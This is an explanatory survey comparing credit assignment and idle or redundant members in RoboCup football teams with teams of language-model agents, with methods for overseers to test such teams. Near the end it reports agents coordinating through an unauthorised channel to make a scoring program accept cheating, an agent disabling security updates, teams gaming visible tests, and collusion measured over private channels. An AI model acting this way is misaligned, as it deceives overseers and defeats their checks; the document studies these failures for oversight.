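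The replays show roughly how noisy the original scores were. Each entrant played in 2,800 of them, and its score had a standard error of about 0.15 goals, so the result of a single game typically varied by about eight goals. Over the four or five games that an entrant played at the competition, the standard error would have been three to four goals, compared with a gap of 5.2 goals between first and last place.

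The 3D league had the same problem. Its ten entrants played four games, and after 630 replays the winner dropped to fourth while UT Austin Villa rose from joint seventh to second. Physical robots can't replay thousands of games. The 2014 drop-in competition for physical robots had 300 minutes of play, and Genter, Stone and Laue (2015) believed it was the largest ad hoc teamwork experiment on robots at the time.

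WrightEagle finished first in the main 2D competition, where its players had one another as teammates, but was clearly the worst among strangers. This result isn't noise, but MacAlpine and colleagues treat it as an outlier and don't explain it. The rank correlation between entrants' performance in ordinary matches and in the drop-in replays is about 0.6 without WrightEagle, but only about 0.1 with it. In the 3D league, the correlation is about 0.7. Ordinary results are therefore some guide to how a player will do among strangers, but they can be completely misleading.

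A player can get a high drop-in score without cooperating. When MacAlpine and colleagues changed their own 3D player so that it only dribbled and never kicked, its score rose from 0.78 to 1.37. They suggest that it was better on the ball than most of its teammates, so passing to them tended to hurt the team. For the physical robots, the organisers added three judges and told them to mark each player's teamwork from 0 to 10, disregarding skill. Of the six entrants, the same one ranked best by both the judges' marks and goal difference, and the same two ranked worst. This may be because good teamwork won matches, or because the judges found it hard to ignore skill.

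### Separating teamwork from skill

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to remove skill from the score. They first had each player fill a whole team with copies of itself and play against teams of every other player. From those results they calculated the goal difference that its skill alone should produce in mixed teams, and subtracted it:

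teamwork(a) = drop-in score(a) − Σ m(a, b) / (K(N − 1))

Here m(a, b) is the average margin by which a team of copies of a beats a team of copies of b, K is the number of players on each side, and N is the number of players in the competition.

The formula was tested on ten players built with known faults. Two players walked at each of five speeds, and one of each pair had poor teamwork: it went for the ball even if an unfamiliar teammate was closer. Copies of the fastest player beat the slower ones by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals. There were two players at each slower speed, so the margins add up to 8.22, and dividing by 5 × 9 gives an expected score of about 0.18. The fast player with poor teamwork averaged 0.11 in mixed teams, so its teamwork score was −0.07. Its raw score was better than those of three players with normal teamwork, but the teamwork score correctly ranked all five players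 with normal teamwork above all five with poor teamwork.

The formula failed when the players' speeds varied more. A slow player with poor teamwork then scored higher than three faster players with normal teamwork, probably because the formula treats a team as the average of its members. A whole team of very slow players loses badly, but one slow player among faster ones does little harm because a teammate gets to the ball. The slowest player had an expected score of −0.71 and an actual score of −0.27, so it appeared to be an excellent teammate.

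MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding reference players that differed in speed but had the same teamwork, and measuring how much the formula favoured the slow ones. Among the ten entrants to the 2015 competition, HfutEngine3D had the highest teamwork score before the correction but came eighth after it, when UT Austin Villa, the researchers' own entry, came first. UT Austin Villa's player deliberately avoided running into teammates, while most of the players with low scores got in their teammates' way when going for the ball.

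Adding five reference players to the 2015 entrants also raised the number of possible line-ups to 378,378. MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 of them and predicted the others with a model that adds up a strength for each player, a bonus or penalty for each pair of teammates, and another for each pair of opponents. With 15 players, the model has 225 numbers to estimate. In two earlier tests where they knew the full results, predictions based on half the games cut the average squared error by about 50% and 70%, compared with using only the scores from those games.

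The model has to include pairs of players because a player's strength alone doesn't predict how well it will do in a given team. Even pairs may not be enough, since the value of a decoy's run depends on two teammates at once.

### The same player in different teams

The most direct way to measure a player's contribution is to remove the player. Barrett and Stone (2015) did this in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, using Half Field Offense and a newcomer that joined attackers from seven RoboCup teams. They compared each attack with the same team playing one player short, which amounts to measuring a difference reward from outside.

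The newcomer had learned a separate policy for playing with each of the seven teams, from 100,000 attempts per team, but wasn't told which team it had joined. One version chose among its policies by trying them and counting goals. After 100 attempts, its team of two was scoring 37.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% when the other attacker played alone. In a team of four, the same method reached 34.1%, compared with 29.0% for three attackers. The newcomer therefore added about 19 percentage points to the small team's scoring rate and five to the larger team's. The larger team also faced more defenders, which ran a different program, so team size wasn't the only difference.

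A newcomer also scored less often when it picked one of its seven policies at random than when it knew its teammates and used the matching policy. A single policy trained on data from all seven teams did worse than the matching one too. In Barrett and Stone's best method, the newcomer compared its teammates' movements with records of the seven teams and gradually shifted towards the policy for the most similar team. Within 25 attempts it did about as well as a newcomer that had known the team from the start. This is easier than joining true strangers, because the newcomer had practised with every team it could meet.

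So the newcomer has no single value that an observer could find by measuring more carefully. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone's results also suggest this, since the keepers they trained kept the ball for much less time with an unfamiliar passer. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported a more extreme case in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Trained agents did far worse when paired with agents trained separately, and some scored almost nothing.

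A player's average contribution over many teams still depends on which teammates it had. The decoy adds 0.2 to the chance of a goal when it plays with P and S, and nothing when it plays with S alone. If it spends half its time in each team, its average contribution is 0.1, which is wrong for both. The Shapley value and the drop-in score are averages of this kind, each over its own set of teams. They are useful for judging a player that may join any team, but they are little help in deciding whether to keep a player in its current team. To decide that, the observer has to test that team with and without the player, or with a replacement.

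### When no single rating fits

Comparing whole teams avoids the need to divide credit, but a team's results depend on its opponents, much as a player's depend on teammates. Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a million matches among ten trained two-a-side teams and found three that formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

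No single rating can describe a cycle, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. Elo ratings predict the result of a match from the gap between two numbers:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_A − R_B)/400))

B had the highest rating of the ten, at 1,084, and A was fifth, at 1,016. This formula gives B about a 60% chance of beating A, and Liu and colleagues put the prediction at 62%, but B won only 40.3% of its games against A. The ratings also depend on who enters. Adding ten copies of C to the tournament would raise B's rating by giving it more easy matches, even though B had not improved.

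Liu and colleagues instead used *Nash averaging*, which David Balduzzi and others proposed in 2018. The method treats evaluation as a game between two managers, who each secretly choose one of the ten teams to play and may choose at random with any probabilities. It finds a mix of teams for one manager that no choice by the other can beat on average, then rates every team by how well it does against that mix.

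If we ignore draws and treat the three percentages as win rates, the mix would be about 46% A, 33% B and 21% C. Against this mix, A's advantage over B cancels its disadvantage against C, and B's and C's advantages and disadvantages cancel in the same way. All three teams therefore get the same rating, which fits the fact that none of them is best. Ten extra copies of C would share C's 21% with the original and leave every rating unchanged. In the actual tournament, the other seven teams received no weight.

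Liu and colleagues then judged newly trained agents by their goal difference against A, B and C, weighted by this mix. The training version that scored highest in an Elo tournament among the new agents was not the one that did best against the three evaluation teams. They took this as a sign that the new agents were less varied than the evaluation teams, so an agent could do well against other new agents and still have weaknesses that a different opponent would expose.

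Nash averaging can't detect a weakness that none of the teams in the pool exploits, and a new team with a different style could change the weights entirely. It also rates a team as a unit, so a weak player whose teammates cover for it gets the same rating as they do.

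## Do teams of language-model agents show the same problems?

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers now run many of these agents in teams. There is direct evidence that these teams can have trouble assigning credit and can have idle members, but there is less evidence about roles. Most of this evidence comes from teams of two to ten agents, far smaller than the largest teams in use.

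### How the teams are built

In one common design, an orchestrating agent splits a job into parts, creates subagents to do them and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls this an agent swarm if the orchestrator creates the subagents during the job and several of them can work at once. Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, can direct up to 100 subagents. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), says K2.5's successor can direct up to 300.

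Other teams are fixed pipelines, in which one agent might write a plan, a second solve the problem and a third check the answer. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that several leading AI companies let users coordinate multiple copies of a model on a shared coding task.

Large groups of agents can also work on one problem in parallel. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its own AI system that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work involved 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

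The members of a team are often copies of one model with different written instructions. This is parameter sharing in which each player's label is a job description instead of a number.

### Dividing the credit

The simplest way to train such a team is to give every agent the same reward for the final answer, but this creates a credit problem. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the answer can be right even if some subagents did badly, and wrong even if some did well. Moonshot avoided the problem by training only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as part of the orchestrator's environment.

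Keepaway research began in the same way, by training only the player with the ball. Fixed teammates also make learning more stable, but fixed subagents never learn to work with the orchestrator.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6% and the swarm scored 78.4%. But a single agent that discarded its history when it grew too long scored 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a team. The swarm's speed advantage was clearer, since it reached the same quality on broad searches 3 to 4.5 times faster. None of these comparisons includes a team whose subagents also learned, so they don't show whether avoiding credit assignment was better than solving it.

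In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a difference reward for a team of two: a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the result when the Solver answers alone. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker earns 1 when its reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 when it doesn't change the result, and −1 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The Solver needs a different rule, because removing it would leave no answer.

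The evidence supports at best a small advantage for this method, CCPO, over the shared reward. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, CCPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems, with each of four models. On other maths tests, it did better in nine comparisons and worse in five. With a different training algorithm, it beat the shared reward on MATH500 for only one of three teams. CCPO also needed extra runs to find out how the Solver would do alone.

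*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trained a planner and several workers, all copies of one model. It describes its credit as based on the Shapley value, but each worker receives a difference reward, which the training program calculates by masking out that worker's contribution. Two workers that find the same fact could both receive no credit, like the redundant decoys in football. The team averaged 32.56 on four search and question-answering tests, compared with 30.81 for the best team trained on a shared reward alone. Some of that gain may come from a separate reward for using tools correctly.

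Teams that work in text have an advantage over footballers, because a developer can often go back to any message, replace it and rerun the rest of the job. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method based on this kind of replay. Suppose a Reasoner writes two plans for the same problem, and an Actor writes four solutions from each. If three solutions from the first plan are correct and one from the second, the plans have success rates of 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its own rate minus the average for the alternatives, so the first gets +0.5 and the second −0.5.

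C3 needs neither a default action nor a critic. But its result is exact, apart from sampling noise, only if the record contains everything that affects the later agents. For example, restoring the conversation doesn't undo an agent's changes to a live database.

Chen and colleagues checked the credit against a reference that ran each alternative 16 more times. C3's rankings, from four runs each, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. They then trained a two-agent team in three ways, five times each:

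| Source of each agent's credit | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| A central critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% |
| One shared score for the whole run | 74.5% |
| Running alternative messages (C3) | 82.8% |

This experiment comes close to the test that the football research lacks. Chen and colleagues kept the team, the starting model and the number of runs the same, and changed only how they arranged the runs and assigned credit. However, the agents had to keep each message to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so part of the gain may have come from learning to be brief. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 raised the starting model's average score on four tests by 2.26 points and MAPPO raised it by 1.17, but each result comes from only one trained model.

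Credit is harder to assign in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split each message's runs in half and ranked the alternatives once with each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for the first message in a two-agent chain, 0.16 in a three-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The correlation fell mainly because the choice of first message hardly affected the ten-agent chain's final answer, though noise also grew somewhat. By their formula, raising the 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 65 runs of each alternative per ranking, instead of two. The decoy in football posed a similar problem, because its effect on the score was small compared with the noise.

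The finding that individual credit can help a small group coordinate also holds in two-agent teams, with one strong result and several modest ones. No one has tested whether it helps a team of a hundred. The football results are a reason for caution about larger teams, since QMIX did well with three attackers but won no full matches.

### Idle agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest parallel with football. It studies ReMA, an earlier method for training two agents to solve maths problems. The agents take turns, with one planning and monitoring progress and the other doing the calculations. Both receive the same reward, based on the final answer.

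Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. This measure is close to the counterfactual policy divergence used for simulated humanoids. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the calculating agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. This agent often copied or summarised the planner's messages, or left its own blank.

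The trained pair scored 74.4% on MATH500, down from 75.0% before training, a difference of only three problems. The results across seven maths tests are more telling, with a single agent trained alone averaging 55.1% and the ReMA team 52.0%.

The cause is partly different from the one in football. ReMA divides each run's training update by the number of turns. Suppose two runs start the same way and both reach the correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short run and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the choices that led to the short run three times as strongly. Blank and copied messages tend to come from shorter runs, so training favors them.

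In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a larger weight also increases the penalty for a short run that gets the answer wrong, so their claim that the rule favours short runs even in that case doesn't follow. The rule therefore explains idleness only when the short runs succeed, which may be why removing it didn't fully solve the problem. Their complete method also rewards messages that influence what follows, and lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again. It kept both agents active and averaged 58.4%.

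In a follow-up comparison, putting the division by turns back into the complete method lowered scores on all four tests, and so did removing the influence reward. But rewarding influence has a weakness, because a misleading message can have as much influence as a helpful one.

ReMA also casts doubt on sharing network layers as a remedy for idle agents. In Half Field Offense, sharing layers encouraged both attackers to take part, presumably because the weaker one gained its teammate's skill. ReMA's agents share all their weights and differ only in their instructions, yet one still became idle, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the cause. In both cases, though, one agent could do the whole job. In Half Field Offense, a single attacker could score into an empty goal.

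CCPO gives an idle Thinker no credit when the Solver would have succeeded alone. But Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, subtracting the Solver's solo result doesn't change the average training update. The subtraction reduces noise without making the Thinker's effort more valuable, and difference rewards had the same limit for idle footballers.

Moonshot found that an orchestrator can leave its whole team idle. Early in training, it tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. To prevent this, the company used the reward

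r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the subtasks they complete. Without r_finish, the orchestrator could collect r_parallel by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully. It could presumably also collect r_finish by assigning trivial subtasks, but Moonshot reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. These exploits resemble the trouble with rewarding passes, except that only the orchestrator was learning, so agents could not learn them together.

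Moonshot also limited the length of each job, measured by its slowest branch instead of the total work. If three subagents working in parallel take 10, 12 and 40 steps, that stage counts as 41 steps, including one for the orchestrator. Adding subagents saves time only if they shorten the 40-step task.

Teams of agents that never trained together can appear to have idle members. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits the output per agent in a debate among N agents with N^(t−1), so the group achieves N^t times as much as one agent. For debates, t was at most 0.13, so ten agents achieved at most about 1.35 times as much as one. In three published studies of human groups, t ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, so ten people would achieve about three to eight times as much as one. But the agents' answers were highly correlated, so the paper attributes the loss to redundancy and does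 not claim that agents try less hard in groups. Footballers are redundant in a similar way when they all chase the ball.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found behaviour closer to free-riding. Its agents played a game in which each could contribute to a shared pool that had to reach a target. Most contributed less when more of their partners ran Grok 4.20, a generous model, though Qwen3-235B did not. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped once the pool reached the target, which is reasonable, but GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less from the start. These agents had a reason to hold back that teammates with one shared reward don't have, because contributing required individual sacrifice.

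*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) looks for a loss of independent effort, which it calls "cognitive loafing", but without having agents actually exchange messages. Its tests can show how a model responds to the idea of having teammates, but they are weaker evidence of how a working team behaves.

Jointly trained teams of language-model agents therefore also show idleness under a shared reward. Teams assembled from separately trained models show redundancy and some free-riding. The football explanation, in which a player loses the chance to practise, doesn't apply to these teams because their models aren't learning.

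### Roles given and roles that emerge

Developers usually assign roles by prompt. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the same agent can browse the web for one task and review another agent's work for the next, with the software changing its instructions and tools each time. CMUnited's footballers also switched roles under an agreement written in advance. Moonshot's Kimi page describes its swarm as working "without predefined roles", but the orchestrator decides what each subagent should do.

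*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether differences would appear among agents with no assigned jobs. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many teammates they had. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

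Identical behaviour fails in this game, as it did for the four agents at the crossroads. Ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so they can never reach 247. If every agent responds to "too high" by lowering its guess by the same amount, the total can also swing back and forth past the target.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl then tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at a different rate.

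Such differences appeared least often in groups with the plain prompt, more often in groups with personas, and most often in groups with the third prompt. Riedl attributes the differences under the plain prompt to random variation and temporary drift. With personas, the differences became more stable, and some agents justified their guesses by their supposed past, including one with experience of "corraling cattle". The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only under the third prompt, which suggests that the agents in those groups had settled into a joint pattern.

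But the success rate didn't differ significantly among the three prompts. Further analysis suggested that the third prompt helped indirectly by making the agents' behaviour more complementary, but this effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Agents using three other capable models also differed more from one another when given personas, while those using the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck deliberating about what to guess.

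This replicates the finding that copies with different labels can behave differently, even without training. In CDS's football scenes, by contrast, numbering the copies wasn't enough for them to learn useful differences. But the benefit of roles did not replicate in this game, where a persona's background has little to do with choosing numbers. A goalkeeper's behaviour, on the other hand, develops because it helps the team win. The result may be different for a task that needs real specialists.

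Riedl did not train the agents, so the experiment can't show whether a team reward would produce roles among language-model agents, as it did among Balch's robots. ReMA shows that training can also make an agent abandon its role. The calculating agent stopped doing the calculations, even though its instructions stayed the same. Only an agent's behaviour, therefore, shows whether it took the role the developer intended in the prompt.

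### Where the comparison with football breaks down

Most teams of language-model agents don't train together. The 2026 survey on orchestration traces found public reports of an orchestrator trained with reinforcement learning for only one of the industrial systems it covered, Kimi K2.5. Other companies may train theirs this way without saying so, but a typical team consists of separately trained models that a developer connected with prompts. Football's results about learning from a team reward don't apply directly to such a team. The drop-in competitions are a better comparison because those players also had to work with teammates they hadn't trained with.

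The drop-in finding that a player's value depends on its teammates seems to carry over. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Qwen3-235B often contributed nothing in the last round, and many groups that included it missed the target. More generous partners made up the shortfall, and a single Grok 4.20 agent was enough for five Qwen3-235B agents to succeed in most games. If Qwen3-235B had contributed 2 each time it gave nothing in the last round, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups containing it would have reached the target. This assumes that the other agents would have made the same choices, which is reasonable for a final round.

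Language-model agents can also exchange whole plans, while players in RoboCup's simulators can send one another only very short messages. In a pipeline, each agent reads the previous one's work before acting, so it doesn't have to guess what that agent will do, as players must when a teammate might go for the same loose ball. Subagents working in parallel may still duplicate one another's work. Language also lets one agent persuade another of something false, which has no close equivalent in football.

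Football has an agreed score, but many jobs for language-model agents don't. CCPO, C3 and ReMA all trained agents on maths problems with known answers. The Navier–Stokes work also had a definite test, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A market report or a piece of legal advice has no such test. A developer can use another model as a judge, but Chen and colleagues note that variation in its judgments adds to the noise in the credit. If the judge has a consistent bias, more accurate credit assignment will train every agent to produce what the judge favours.

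Finally, a swarm's membership can change from minute to minute, while a football team's line-up changes little during a match. A difference reward can still measure what one subagent added to one task, but a Shapley value needs a fixed list of members whose combinations the developer can compare. If the developer removes a subagent, the orchestrator may just create a replacement. The developer then has to decide whether to allow a replacement when rerunning the job. Allowing one measures how much that particular subagent mattered, while forbidding one measures how much the team needed anyone in that position.

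## What should someone overseeing many cooperating agents measure and test?

Someone overseeing a team of language-model agents should test the whole team as well as each member, because agents that work well alone can still fail together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of teams at work and sorted their failures into 14 types, in three classes:

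| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification or repeats a step |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores a teammate's input or doesn't ask for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | Nobody checks the output properly |

Design changes raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures. The shares are a poor guide to causes because verification failures were also common in runs that succeeded, and the teams used weaker models than today's.

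Mistakes can also grow as they pass between agents. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order far too much stock. Those other agents would pass any test that gave them correct figures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar failures in forecasting teams. In one team, later agents never checked whether earlier ones had found real evidence, but the team still gave a confident probability. In another, agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared.

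### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a team of three agents builds a booking page. The planner writes a specification but forgets that customers may live in different time zones. The coder follows the specification, the reviewer approves the code because it matches the specification, and some customers turn up at the wrong hour.

A stricter reviewer would still approve the code, because the code matches the specification. Blaming the reviewer because it acted last is the simplest response and takes no extra runs, but it suggests the wrong remedy.

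A counterfactual replay goes back to one agent's decision, lets that agent decide again and runs the rest of the job from there, much as C3 does in training. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses such replays to find the cause of a failure. A language model may answer differently each time, so each replay needs repeating. The table gives invented results for 20 replays from each agent's turn:

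| Replay starts with | Fault ships |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 20 of 20 |
| Coder | 19 of 20 |
| Planner | 4 of 20 |

Restarting from the planner also redoes the code and the review. Redoing only those two steps hardly helps, so the improvement must come from the new plan. The planner usually accounts for time zones and happened to omit them this time.

The 60 replays take 120 agent turns, as many as 40 complete jobs. The number of turns rises quickly with job length, and 20 replays from every step of a 100-step job would take as many turns as 1,010 complete jobs. Twenty replays are enough to find a large effect like the planner's. But if redoing a step would prevent the fault only one time in 20, 20 replays would have a 36% chance of showing no effect. With 60 replays of that step, the chance falls to 5%.

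Even with complete results, people can disagree about whom to blame. Suppose the reviewer had caught the fault in 5 of its 20 replays. Shah blames the latest decision that makes a clear difference when the agent redoes it, which would be the reviewer's. In the Who&When benchmark, a collection of failed runs released in 2025, blame goes to the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the failure, which would be the planner's. Someone deciding what to fix needs to know both where the fault began and where the last chance to stop it was.

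When a coder introduces a fault and a reviewer misses it, correcting either mistake would stop the fault from shipping, so blaming each agent in full counts the fault twice. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, which averages each decision's effect over different combinations of decisions to keep and decisions to make again. In an artificial test where two of three steps were jointly responsible, those two received 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing. The booking team has seven combinations besides the original run, so running each one 20 times takes 140 runs. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases like this one, and its demonstrations use stand-ins for real tools, so it remains unclear how well it works on a live system.

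Replay also misses mistakes that an agent always makes. If the planner forgot time zones every time, the fault would ship in all 20 replays from every starting point, and no agent would look responsible. COMA misses these mistakes too, because it also compares a decision with the agent's usual behaviour. To find a consistent mistake, the overseer has to change something, for example by inserting a correct plan or using a different model as the planner.

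### Checking the replay itself

A replay is only useful if it recreates the original situation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved simulated jobs at 24 points and restored each saved point five times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when a tool failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when it failed 20% of the time.

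The saved copies omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when the tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores had been the same all along, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it can't show how often such errors would mislead someone investigating a real team.

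An overseer should therefore replay a job unchanged before replaying it with changes. If another company hosts the model, exact repetition may be impossible, and the best available check is whether the unchanged job produces the fault about as often as usual.

Replay also depends on what the developer kept. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and agencies from four other countries recommend a single audit log of all exchanges between agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, says a full investigation also requires outside investigators to run the models themselves and reconstruct the original environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

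### Finding the fault by reading the log

A much cheaper option is to have a language model read the log and identify which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task called failure attribution. On the Who&When benchmark, the best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only about 14%. Picking an agent at random from a team of three would be right a third of the time.

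Later methods have improved on this. *AgenTracer* found that the reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate. It trained a small model for the task that beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) picks out the unusual parts of a log and passes them to an existing method. Across six such methods, this raised accuracy by 11.2% for agents and 7.7% for steps. Current models may do better than these results suggest, but the logs are also getting longer. *SAFARI* notes that some no longer fit into what a model can read at once, so it gives the model tools to search the log.

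Part of the low accuracy may come from the answer key. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, as the booking fault does. In its tests, models did well when their repeated answers to the same question were compared with a range of human answers. This is weak evidence that the answers were right, because the people and the models read the same logs, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that you can't tell from a log whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it.

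*Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by creating failures with a known cause. It replays a successful run up to some point, inserts one error and lets the run continue. It has produced 12,326 failures this way. However, inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, and a single error can't represent the failures with several interacting causes that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes.

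For now, reading the log is most useful for choosing which steps to replay. If a model's top three guesses at the faulty step usually include the right one, replaying only those three steps would make the 100-step job practical.

### Removing and replacing members

Replay explains a single failure. To learn what an agent usually contributes, the overseer can run many jobs with and without it, which amounts to measuring a difference reward. The ACSC's guidance recommends a version of this test, in which agents are evaluated with other agents present and absent.

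If the coder leaves a fault in 5% of jobs and the reviewer catches 80% of those faults, the team ships a fault in 1% of jobs with the reviewer and 5% without. It would take about 144 jobs with the reviewer and 144 without to make that gap twice as large as its standard error. Planting a fault in every job would reveal the reviewer's effect within a handful of jobs, because the team would then ship 20% of the faults with the reviewer and all of them without. But planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones.

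Agents that duplicate each other, like the redundant decoys in football, look worthless if the overseer removes only one at a time. If the team has two reviewers, the overseer should also try removing both at once.

Removing the planner might help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of about 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

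An agent may also do badly because of the work it receives. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the program, and 36.5% when they started from the results of earlier fixes. The lower figure alone would lead someone to underrate the agents. For the booking team, the equivalent test is to give the coder a plan that a person has checked.

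### Unfamiliar teammates and single specialists

The drop-in football competitions showed that a player can be excellent with its usual teammates and poor with unfamiliar ones. This matters for language-model agents because developers often replace one model in a team and agents from different companies increasingly work together.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists possible failures when each agent has its own owner and private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another one has the ability it needs. Cemri and colleagues' list includes nothing similar, because the teams they studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. A team that passes its tests inside one company may therefore fail in new ways when it deals with another company's agents.

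With four candidates for each of the three positions in the booking team, there are 64 possible teams, and testing each on 20 jobs would take 1,280 runs. Testing only the current team and the nine teams that differ from it by one member would take 200 runs. But those tests would miss the problem if a new coder and a new reviewer each worked well with the current team but badly with each other.

The overseer also needs to know whether the team depends on one specialist. The direct test is to disable that agent partway through a job and see whether the others can finish it. In a swarm, the overseer should run the test twice, once with the orchestrator allowed to create a replacement and once without.

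Too little difference between agents is also a risk. If the reviewer is a copy of the coder, it may overlook the same things. In the earlier example, the team shipped a fault in 1% of jobs because the reviewer caught 80% of the coder's faults. If the reviewer instead missed 80%, the team would ship a fault in 4% of jobs. An overseer can measure this overlap by giving both agents the same set of old faults and counting how many neither finds. Measures of behavioural diversity such as SND are less useful for this, because two agents can write very differently and still miss the same faults.

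A copy can still be a useful reviewer if the work is presented as someone else's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that, in maths and logic problems, models corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

### Rewards that rise without better work

An overseer should track at least one measure of success that the agents aren't trained or scored on. Suppose a coding team's score is the share of visible tests it passes, and the overseer keeps a second set hidden. If the visible score rises from 80% to 95% while the hidden one stays at 70%, the team is probably learning to satisfy the visible tests instead of writing better programs. The hidden tests lose their value if developers use the results to choose between teams, because this selects for teams that happen to do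 well on them.

This check doesn't show whether one agent or several caused the gap. In the ACSC's example, a single agent rewarded for keeping a system running might disable security updates because they require restarts. But language-model agents can also exploit a score together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised channel, and agents coordinated for days to make a scoring program accept cheating. The incident fits the definition of a joint exploit, and also of collusion because the agents worked against the people they were meant to serve. Football research has no documented case like it.

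*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, identifies three ways that groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Unlike the other two, collusion involves successful cooperation, so tests of teamwork would not reveal it.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measured collusion in tasks such as scheduling meetings and sharing out software work. They gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared the results with teams in which everyone could read every message. For each agent, they calculated how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice, which they call its regret. A pair's advantage is then

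advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the others could each have earned 0.3 more and the pair only 0.1 more, the pair's advantage is 0.2. A language model also read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

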